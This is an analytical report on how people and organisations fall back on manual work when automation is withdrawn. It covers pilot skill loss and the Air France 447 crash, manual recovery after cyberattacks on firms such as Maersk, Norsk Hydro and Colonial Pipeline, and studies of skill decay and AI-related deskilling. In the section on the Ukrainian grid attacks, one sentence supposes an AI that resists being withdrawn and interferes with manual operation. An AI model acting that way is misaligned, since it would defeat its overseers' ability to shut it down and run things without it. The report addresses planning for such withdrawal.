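Some weaknesses had nothing to do with time away. Half of all the pilots, spread across the three groups, incorrectly programmed a holding pattern, a routine procedure in which an aircraft circles while it waits. The computer handles most of it, and the pilots may never have learned it well. Each group had four pilots per aircraft type, so the study can suggest which skills fade but is too small to measure how fast. It also measures something different from the NASA experiment, because a retired pilot recalled to duty would mainly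 need to relearn the machine, whereas a working pilot whose automation fails needs the navigation and fault-finding skills that the machine normally replaces.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published in July 2012, describes a handover from automation in which the pilots had to do several unfamiliar things at once.

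The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storms, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain was on his rest period. At 02:10:05 UTC, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and then the autothrottle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling. One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled. It would have stayed close to level flight if he had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were.

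The probes were clear again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling fast. The warning system added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the handover.

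The BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in handling unreliable airspeed or flying by hand. The crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. Crews on other A330s and A340s had met the same fault in cruise and landed safely. But within the first minute, pilots had to recognise the fault, recall the procedure and fly gently by hand in thin air.

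Pilots get little practice at hand flying in high-altitude cruise on ordinary flights, because they generally have to use the autopilot where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. In IATA's survey, only 168 of 3,778 pilots said they had recent experience of it. The simulator is the only practical place to learn, and since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots there to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Surprise is harder to rehearse, and AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that 92% of respondents to the same survey wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected switches between automatic and manual flight.

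### A smaller network of radio beacons

Pilots navigating by hand still need something on the ground or in the aircraft to show them where they are. For decades US aircraft flew along routes marked by VOR beacons, radio stations whose signal gives a pilot the direction to or from the station. Casner and colleagues used these beacons in their navigation test. Most aircraft now use GPS, but the FAA decided to keep some beacons as a fallback, called the VOR Minimum Operational Network, rather than close them all to save money. It is cutting the number of beacons from almost 900 to about 590 by 2030.

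The FAA sized the beacon network to keep a minimum service if GPS fails. A pilot flying at least 5,000 feet above the ground almost anywhere in the 48 contiguous states should be able to follow the beacons to a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles and land there without GPS. Flying the full 100 miles takes 50 minutes at 120 knots, a typical speed for a small aircraft. US rules require a 45-minute fuel reserve for flights on instruments, so most pilots should have enough fuel.

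Covering the 48 states at 5,000 feet would take roughly 190 beacons if the land were flat. At that height a pilot can receive a beacon from up to about 70 nautical miles away, so in the most efficient pattern each one covers a hexagon of about 2.6 × 70², or 12,700 square nautical miles, of the states' 2.4 million or so. The FAA keeps about three times as many beacons as this estimate, partly because mountains block the signal. It has retained most of the beacons in the western ranges for that reason. It also needs beacons to guide landings at the chosen airports and to serve military users and flights arriving over the oceans.

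Airliners have another fallback that needs no hand navigation. Their flight computers can work out their position from separate distance-measuring ground stations, so the FAA keeps the VOR network mainly for aircraft that lack this equipment. This is a good arrangement, because none of the 16 airline pilots in the NASA study practised using VOR beacons on normal flights. Pilots of smaller aircraft do need to know how to navigate by VOR. Halting departures, the fallback used in the US air traffic control failure, would not help them if GPS failed while they were in cloud.

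### Is advice enough?

Airlines have serious reasons for limiting hand flying. Fatal accident rates have fallen with each generation of more automated aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that European airlines' flight data show more unstable approaches and abandoned landings where pilots are allowed to fly by hand. Europe's airspace is also crowded, and many of its procedures need the precision of an autopilot. Hand flying adds to the work of the second pilot, who has to monitor the first and handle the radio. Some airlines offer simulator time instead. Ryanair lets crews book a simulator and choose their own exercises without an examiner, and Emirates gives pilots half an hour on a demanding hand-flown approach.

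Pilots keep up basic handling and confidence better by hand flying on ordinary flights, but simulators are better for practising rare failures. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, objects that simulator practice can't replace regular hand flying on normal flights. However, a pilot learns little about a stall or a blocked airspeed probe on a calm approach to Oklahoma City, the FAA's example of a good place to practise.

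The weakness of letting airlines decide how much pilots fly by hand is that they bear the costs immediately, through abandoned landings, extra fuel and more deviations to investigate, while the benefit comes on a rare flight years later, when the pilot may work for someone else. Airlines suffer badly from a crash, so they have some reason to keep pilots in practice. But as the automation fails less often, that reason weakens, as it does for the employers in Singh, Ghosh and Dai's model. An airline can ban raw-data approaches without breaking any US or European rule on manual flying.

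Regulators also know little about how much pilots practice. A 2016 audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often airline pilots fly by hand. 50SkyShades reported that only five of the 19 airline simulator plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. In the survey Halldale described, 30% of the airlines admitted they had limited knowledge of their own pilots' manual skills. Aircraft already record when the autopilot is on, so regulators could require airlines to report how long it is on. These reports would begin to supply the evidence that the FAA's advisers said they lacked when they rejected quotas in 2016.

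A pilot could still meet a quota of minutes with the wrong kind of practice, such as following the flight director on clear days, which Casner and colleagues think is probably not enough to keep even instrument skills sharp. A tired pilot might also be tempted to hand-fly in poor conditions at the end of the month to meet the quota. A better rule would require each pilot to complete specific tasks at fixed intervals, such as flying a raw-data arrival without the flight computer and handling an unannounced instrument fault.

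## What happened when companies went back to manual operation after cyberattacks?

Airlines and nuclear plants train their staff for foreseen failures, but most companies that went back to manual work after a cyberattack had never rehearsed it on that scale. The attacks resemble a sudden withdrawal of automation because they disabled most of the companies' software at once but left the people, buildings and machines in place. In most cases the machines could still run, but staff no longer had the information they needed about orders, customers and stock.

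### Ukraine's power companies, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened breakers, the switches that disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

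Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by a US cybersecurity training institute. This was much easier than a black start because the high-voltage grid that supplied the three companies was still live and its equipment was mostly undamaged. Crews only had to reconnect what the hackers had disconnected.

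Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, give much of the credit for the recovery to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. These operators already knew how to respond to lightning strikes and equipment faults, and ordinary repair work had probably kept the skill alive without special training.

The companies restored power within hours, but more than two months later they still could not operate the breakers remotely. According to Lee and Conway, they went without automation for almost a year. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take about 210 people working 40 hours a week (50 × 168 / 40). The companies may have managed with fewer by sending crews only when needed, but each switching operation would then have had to wait for a crew to arrive.

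The SANS analysts warned that utilities which rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. Similarly, in SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*, Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, expected such an attack to do less damage in the United States or western Europe but thought operators there could find it harder to restore power. Neither warning came with figures, and Lee sells protection against such attacks. The worry is still reasonable, because a utility that can switch everything from one room has little everyday reason to employ enough crews to visit every substation at once.

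### Attackers who also hinder the recovery

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power companies damaged the equipment that linked control rooms to substations, erased computers, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written for E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, concludes that they did this to prevent an automated recovery. Crews could still restore power by closing breakers by hand.

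CISA recommends that contingency plans assume the control system is actively working against safe operation, whereas a fallback for accidents can assume that the broken system will stay broken and do nothing else. Operators therefore need to be able to cut the system off before they send crews out, or it may undo their work. E-ISAC's analysis advises utilities to prepare to remove whole sections of their networks and run on manual control alone, and to restart the grid in separate islands if they cannot quickly replace damaged equipment. An AI that resisted withdrawal could interfere with manual operation in the same way.

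A second attack a year later may have targeted the manual recovery. In December 2016 hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that a hurried manual restart could cause lasting damage. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, the attackers had learned from the 2015 attack that crews would go out and close the breakers, and planned to exploit that response.

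According to Lee and Conway, software in the 2016 attack did in 45 seconds what had taken about 20 people 45 minutes the year before. Attackers can copy software to another substation with almost no extra work, but defenders need another crew for each one. A country with enough staff to recover from an attack on 50 substations may not have enough for 500.

In December 2025 hackers damaged remote-control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the national cyber-response team. Grid operators could no longer communicate with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attack caused no blackout, partly because the farms could run without outside instructions.

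### Maersk, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world, including Maersk, a Danish group that carried about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. Maersk's ships and cranes still worked, but the company no longer knew enough about its cargo, and a terminal can do little with thousands of identical-looking containers if nobody knows what is in them or where they are going.

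Maersk's ships sailed normally after the 2017 cyberattack, but the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, according to chief executive Søren Skou. The company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed until 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported that Maersk could not accept new orders the day after the attack. Online booking resumed two days later, according to Smith's *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (2017).

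In the meantime, Maersk staff used Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes. One customer service team set up its own way of taking bookings and accepted more than 30,000, according to Fraud Conference News' *Implementing the Lessons Learned From Maersk's Major Cyberattack*. Maersk's technology chief, Adam Banks, told Computer Weekly that the company had plans for losing a single asset, such as a terminal, but not for losing everything at once.

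Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that the company's volume had fallen by only 20% and that staff had handled the other 80% manually (Cullen, 2018). People often cite this remark as proof of how much a large company can do by hand. Snabe did not say how he had measured the drop, and he said Maersk had rebuilt its systems in ten days. A 20% drop for ten days would equal only two days of normal volume.

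The company's results suggest a larger loss. CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller* (2017) reports that the shipping line's volume fell by 2.5% in the third quarter while the world market grew by 5%. If the line would otherwise have grown with the market, it carried about 7% less than expected (0.975 / 1.05), or more than six days of normal volume. Some customers probably stayed away after the systems came back, although the line might have lost some market share without the attack. The cost of moving each container also rose by 3.9%, excluding changes in fuel prices.

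The attack on Maersk destroyed almost every copy of Active Directory, the Windows database that controls who may log in to what. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), one copy survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken the server offline. Maersk's corporate jet collected the drive, which saved up to four weeks. The company also brought in 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. Its internet-based phones had failed, so Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper.

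After the NotPetya attack, Maersk restored its global applications in two weeks and rebuilt all its laptops in four, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery* (2019). Banks later said that full recovery took three months and cost $700 million, not counting lost revenue. In its 2017 results, Maersk reported a financial impact of $250 million to $300 million. The reported figure is more reliable for the effect on that year's profit, but it may leave out some of the later rebuilding.

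### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

A ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, affected its plants very differently. Early on 19 March 2019, the ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them, spread through the company's office network. Norsk Hydro cut all its network links, and some production lines stopped while other plants switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Managers put up paper notices telling staff not to turn on their computers.

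Most factories could keep running because their machines were not directly connected to the office network, according to a feature by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. But they could not run for long without customer lists and order books. Two days after the attack, the division that shapes aluminium into parts for cars and buildings was at 50% of capacity (Insurance Journal, 2019), while the smelters in Norway kept running, partly by hand.

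Most of that division then recovered quickly. Its three main units reached 70% to 80% of normal output after a week, according to AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. The fourth unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill. It reached 20% the next day and 40% to 50% the day after, according to Norsk Hydro. About two weeks after the attack, it was at 60% and the other three averaged 85%, according to Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*.

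This is probably because Building Systems needs more information for each thing it makes. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while customers order building parts in particular shapes and lengths. According to Norsk Hydro, Building Systems' technical staff in Britain drew plans with pencils and rulers and sent them to customers by fax or WhatsApp. This kept some orders moving, but a person can draw only a few plans a day.

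Elsewhere at Hydro, one plant took old computers out of storage to print orders, bought most of the printers and paper at a local shop, and had its sales staff carry the orders to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Staff searched filing cabinets for manuals and called in retired colleagues to help. Hydro also had a backup system independent of its office network.

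By 5 April most of Hydro's production was back to normal or close to it, but billing, invoicing and reporting were still delayed (Claims Journal, 2019). The company refused to pay a ransom and rebuilt its systems at an estimated cost of $50 million to $70 million, according to the IMD business school case study *Northmen vs. pirates*.

### Why Colonial stopped a working pipeline

Colonial Pipeline shut down its entire 5,500-mile network after a ransomware attack in May 2021. The network carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 am on 7 May, and the shutdown was complete by 6:10 am. As far as investigators could tell, the hackers did not reach the pipeline's pumps and valves.

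Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that the company had stopped the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that managers also stopped it because the attack had disabled the billing system and they worried that they could not work out how much to charge customers for fuel. Both reasons may be true. Within an hour of finding the ransom note, managers could not have known how far the hackers had got.

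Colonial does not own most of the fuel it carries. It sends petrol, diesel and jet fuel from many owners through the same pipe, one batch after another, so it has to know who owns each batch and where it should leave the pipe. Without the office systems that track this, staff might be able to run the pumps by hand and still deliver the wrong fuel to customers.

Colonial moved some fuel during the shutdown, partly by running sections manually with fuel already on hand. By the evening of 11 May it had delivered about 967,000 barrels, roughly 9% of what it would normally carry in four and a half days at about 2.5 million barrels a day. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May, but panic buying had made the shortage worse and more than 10,000 filling stations had run out of at least one type of fuel.

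Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI recovered roughly half of it. A year later the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of almost $1 million, alleging among other things that the company had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had added to the disruption.

If billing had been the only problem, keeping the pipeline open would probably have cost much less than shutting it down. Colonial's revenue was about $1.3 billion in 2020, or $3.6 million a day. A government could have promised to cover a week of unpaid fees for about $25 million, far less than the fuel shortage cost drivers and businesses. Colonial would still have needed to track the batches, so an operator preparing for isolation under a programme like CI Fortify should check whether it can also schedule deliveries from inside the isolated network.

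### The Irish health service, May 2021

On 14 May 2021, a week after the Colonial attack, ransomware struck Ireland's public health service, the HSE. The HSE switched off its entire network that morning to contain the attack. Hospitals lost access to patient records, scans and laboratory results, so staff went back to handwritten notes and carried results between departments.

Hospitals kept emergency care going by cancelling much of their other care. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, cancelled most outpatient visits except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. A senior HSE manager said the health service was losing up to about 7,000 appointments a day across the country. The service sent some urgent cancer patients to private hospitals for radiotherapy.

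On 20 May the attackers handed over the decryption key without payment, which no planner could have counted on. Even so, the HSE did not finish decrypting its servers until 21 September, more than four months after the attack. PwC, which reviewed the attack for the HSE, concluded that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key. It also criticised the HSE for relying on the goodwill of its staff. The direct cost was roughly €100 million.

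### Three attacks in 2025

Over the Easter weekend in April 2025, hackers attacked Marks & Spencer, a British retailer. The company kept its shops open but stopped taking online orders for 46 days, from 25 April to 10 June. Staff went back to pen and paper to keep track of food, which led to empty shelves and more waste. The company expected the attack to cost it about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings. At a parliamentary hearing that July, its top lawyer, Nick Folland, advised other businesses to make sure they could run on pen and paper for a while.

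Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, lost its ordering and shipping systems on 29 September 2025. Its six breweries were producing beer again within days, but employees took orders by hand, partly by fax, and shipped a smaller range of products. In October, sales of beer and other alcoholic drinks were a little over 90% of the previous year's level, while soft drink sales were about 60%. Asahi resumed electronic ordering in December and expected deliveries to return to normal by February 2026.

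Jaguar Land Rover could not switch to building cars manually after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The British carmaker shut down its systems, and its factories stood idle until a gradual restart began on 8 October. Modern car factories build vehicles to different specifications on the same line and rely on software to get each part to the right car at the right moment. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were small suppliers that had not been hacked but had nobody to sell parts to.

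### The cases side by side

| Case | Manual work began | Output on the fallback | How long | Cost | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grids, 2015 | Within hours | All customers reconnected in 3 to 6 hours | Over two months by hand | Damaged equipment and months of extra labour | Crews who could close breakers by hand |
| Maersk, 2017 | Within days | About 80% of volume, according to its chairman | Two weeks for main applications, three months in full | $250–300 million in 2017 accounts | Improvised booking, a surviving database copy, 10,000 outside staff |
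| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Same day | Smelters near normal; division hit hardest at 50% after two days | Output near normal in two and a half weeks | $50–70 million | Separate factory machines, old computers, retired staff, independent backup |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Within about three days, on some lines | Roughly 9% | Five days | $4.4 million ransom, half recovered, plus a fuel shortage | Fuel already on hand, local manual control |
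| Irish health service, 2021 | Same day | Emergencies continued; up to 7,000 appointments a day lost | Over four months | About €100 million | Paper records, staff goodwill, private hospitals, the attackers' key |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Within days | Shops open, no online orders | 46 days without online orders | About £300 million before insurance and savings | Pen and paper in shops |
| Asahi, 2025 | Within days | October sales: alcohol about 90%, soft drinks about 60% | About two months | Lost sales and delayed deliveries | Orders by hand and fax, a smaller range |
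| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No manual production | None | Over five weeks | £1.9 billion across the UK economy | Nothing comparable |

The output figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Maersk's figure is a share of cargo, Asahi's is a share of the previous year's sales, and the Ukrainian figure is a count of customers with power. That count doesn't reflect that the Ukrainian companies were running their grids with much less control than usual.

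Several companies recovered partly through luck. Nobody at Maersk had planned the power cut in Lagos, and no hospital could have expected the hackers to hand over the key. The plant that found old computers in its storeroom had kept them by chance. Companies could arrange most of these things in advance by keeping an offline copy of the login database, a printed list of phone numbers and a few old printers, and by making an agreement with recently retired staff. These measures would cost much less than any of the attacks did.

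The cases also suggest which jobs would be hardest to take back from AI. Smelting metal and closing breakers by hand were easier than matching thousands of orders with thousands of customers. Companies mostly use language models for this kind of office work, such as reading orders, scheduling deliveries, handling bills and answering customers. A factory with no AI on its production line might still stop if the AI handling its orders failed, just as Colonial's pipeline stopped after an attack on the company's business computers.

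### Why these cases may look better than they should

Companies that cope well are more willing to talk about it. Most of NotPetya's victims said little, according to the Los Angeles Times, and analysts praised Maersk for being open. Norsk Hydro became a well-known example partly because it held regular press briefings. It is harder to learn from companies that fail. KNP, a British haulage group more than 150 years old, went out of business in 2023 after a ransomware attack locked its data, and about 700 people lost their jobs. KNP was already short of money, but a study of only the companies that recovered would miss it.

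The recoveries were also short, and staff worked at a pace they could not have kept up. Banks described 20-hour days at Maersk, and the manager of the Hydro plant with the old computers lived on site for the first week. These recoveries are therefore weak evidence of what a company could deliver after six months, when staff have returned to normal hours and some have resigned. However, a company that expected a long outage could hire and train people, which none of these companies had time to do.

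Most of these companies also got help from organizations that the attack had not affected. Maersk borrowed engineers from other firms, and private hospitals treated some Irish cancer patients.

Such help is scarcer when many companies depend on one supplier, as an attack in September 2025 showed on a small scale. Hackers disabled check-in software made by Collins Aerospace, and airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin went back to handwritten boarding passes and bag labels or used spare laptops. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of the following Monday's departures because staff could not check in passengers quickly enough by hand. Many airlines there used the same software, so passengers could not simply switch to another one.

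Most importantly, the employees still knew their work. Snabe warned at Davos that this advantage would not last, because companies would no longer be able to rely on human resilience to get through an attack once all documents were digital and ships sailed themselves.

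## How fast do people and organisations lose skills they no longer use?

Psychologists have studied skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice, for more than a century. More recently, researchers have tested people who worked or studied with AI and then had to manage without it. Much less is known about how organisations lose skills, and most of that evidence comes from single cases.

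### How quickly does a trained skill fade?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results covering 8,719 people. In a typical study, researchers trained a group to a set standard, then tested it immediately and again after a period without practice. The pooled effect size, d, is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A d of −1 means the average person has dropped to a level that about 84% of the group exceeded at the end of training.

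| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d | Share of the group that scored above this level at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 49% |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.03 | 85% |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.54 | 94% |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.95 | 83% |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 74% |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.42 | 92% |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.04 | 85% |
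| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.28 | 90% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Different studies tested different tasks at each interval, so the losses do not grow steadily and the table can't serve as a forgetting curve. Half of the results come from gaps of one to seven days and only three from gaps of more than a year. Laboratory studies produced 88% of the results, and people in them usually learn a task just for the experiment. An accountant with 20 years' practice would probably lose much less in a week.

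Performance fell by an average of 1.18 standard deviations on mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.76 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.02 and speed by only 0.33, so people out of practice may work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. The 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they could still handle the aircraft but made navigation errors. People lost far less skill when they were tested under the same conditions as in training, although only four results came from changed conditions.

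*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review that covers longer gaps, combines 1,344 effects from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months, and in speed after roughly 13. At that monthly rate, an organisation that could tolerate an accuracy loss of no more than a quarter of a standard deviation would need refreshers about every three months, roughly as often as nuclear operators and airline pilots have to practise. The review does not cover mostly mental work, such as a clerk's or programmer's.

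### Relearning is faster than learning

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured relearning on himself in the 1880s. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. He defined savings as the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

savings = (original time − relearning time) / original time.

When Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables, he saved about a third of the original learning time after a day and about a fifth after a month. People generally retain meaningful material better than nonsense, so savings on a real job are probably higher, though they will vary with the job.

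Savings, the share of the original training time that people avoid when they relearn a skill, determine how long a fallback takes to rebuild. If claims clerks originally needed 12 weeks of training and their savings are 50%, a refresher takes six weeks. New recruits have no savings, so they need all 12 weeks and someone to teach them.

Relearning also changes what a test of a fallback should measure. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. A grid operator reconnecting a dead line may get only one attempt, so the first try matters most. A clerk who handles 15 claims a day can start poorly and still be useful within days, so the speed of relearning matters more.

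Employers can slow the loss by continuing to train people after they first get a task right, which psychologists call overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite a US Army experiment in which soldiers who got more practice at taking apart and reassembling a machine gun later forgot less of the procedure. Their own pooled figures showed little benefit, but only 30 of the 178 results included information on overlearning.

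### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known study of AI and skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which the system was active only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was installed.

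The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined on days without AI. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

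The researchers suggest that the doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might also find fewer adenomas. He doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

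The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Either the AI made up for only half of a real loss of skill, or something else, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients, reduced detection on days with and without AI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

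It also did not test what happens when doctors lose access to AI, because they were still using it on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that did. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

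| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. A modest loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They had also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because some disliked it and paid it little attention, so they may not have come to depend on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

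Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop, if AI caused it, may disappear once AI is permanently removed. That would help in a long withdrawal, but less in the first days. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI detection performed better in later colonoscopies than those taught without it, but it covered only six doctors and relied on existing records.

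### Never learning the skill in the first place

The Polish doctors already knew how to find adenomas, but someone who uses AI from the first day may never learn to do the work alone. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one, and argues that most data on AI use cover only the first. The quantity that matters is the change in unaided ability over a period of AI use.

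Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and had no detectable loss on the exam.

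Professional programmers showed a similar loss in a 2026 experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, who asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who could use AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish the task significantly faster. Engineers who kept asking the AI how the code worked tended to do better than those who handed it the task. However, the engineers chose how to use the AI, so stronger engineers may have asked more questions.

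Fan's review includes trials with gains and null results as well:

| What people did | Participants | How they used AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics practice | About 1,000 in the whole trial | Could ask for solutions | 17% lower exam score |
| Mathematics practice | Same trial | Hints only | No detectable loss |
| Studied, then took a surprise test after 45 days | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower |
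| Several trials combined | 1,222 | Could ask for solutions or hints | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Wrote essays | 117 | ChatGPT support | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Took a supervised test | 211 | Free use of an assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Practised empathic conversation | 968 | AI assessed and guided their own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

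People did best when they did the task themselves and the AI commented on it. Fan thinks the most likely explanation is that they did more of the thinking. This is not established, because the experiments could control which type of AI tool people used but not how much thinking they did.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Two days later, 41% of those with AI help could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

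*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute after it was removed, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users' skill suffered when AI replaced practice, but not when they used it alongside practice. The study observed users' real habits and could not assign them to use AI in a particular way.

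For fallback planning, never having learned a skill is a more serious problem than having lost it, because there is no earlier learning to shorten the training. The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is also stronger than the evidence that it erodes one they have, because the experiments with learners used random assignment far more often than the studies of experienced workers.

### The accounting firm that dropped its software

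In papers published in 2018 and 2023, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had relied on software for years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly themselves, although they were still responsible for the accounts.

Basic depreciation is easy to calculate. A machine that costs €100,000 and lasts ten years loses €10,000 of its value in the books each year. Exceptions are harder, such as when a client sells the machine halfway through a year or pays for an upgrade that makes it last longer. An accountant who never works through these cases can forget the rules without noticing, because the software keeps producing correct figures.

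The 2023 paper describes a loop. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped maintaining their own knowledge, and checked its results less carefully. Their skills then declined, which made them rely on the software even more. This could continue without the staff or managers being aware of it. The firm discovered the loss only when it removed the software.

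The evidence comes mainly from what employees at one firm told researchers, so the case shows that such a loss can happen but not how common it is. It is still the closest parallel to withdrawing AI from office work. Frimpong adds that an organisation's checklists and approval steps, once shaped by AI, may stay the same after the AI is withdrawn. Retrained staff would then be trying to work without AI in an office still organised around it.

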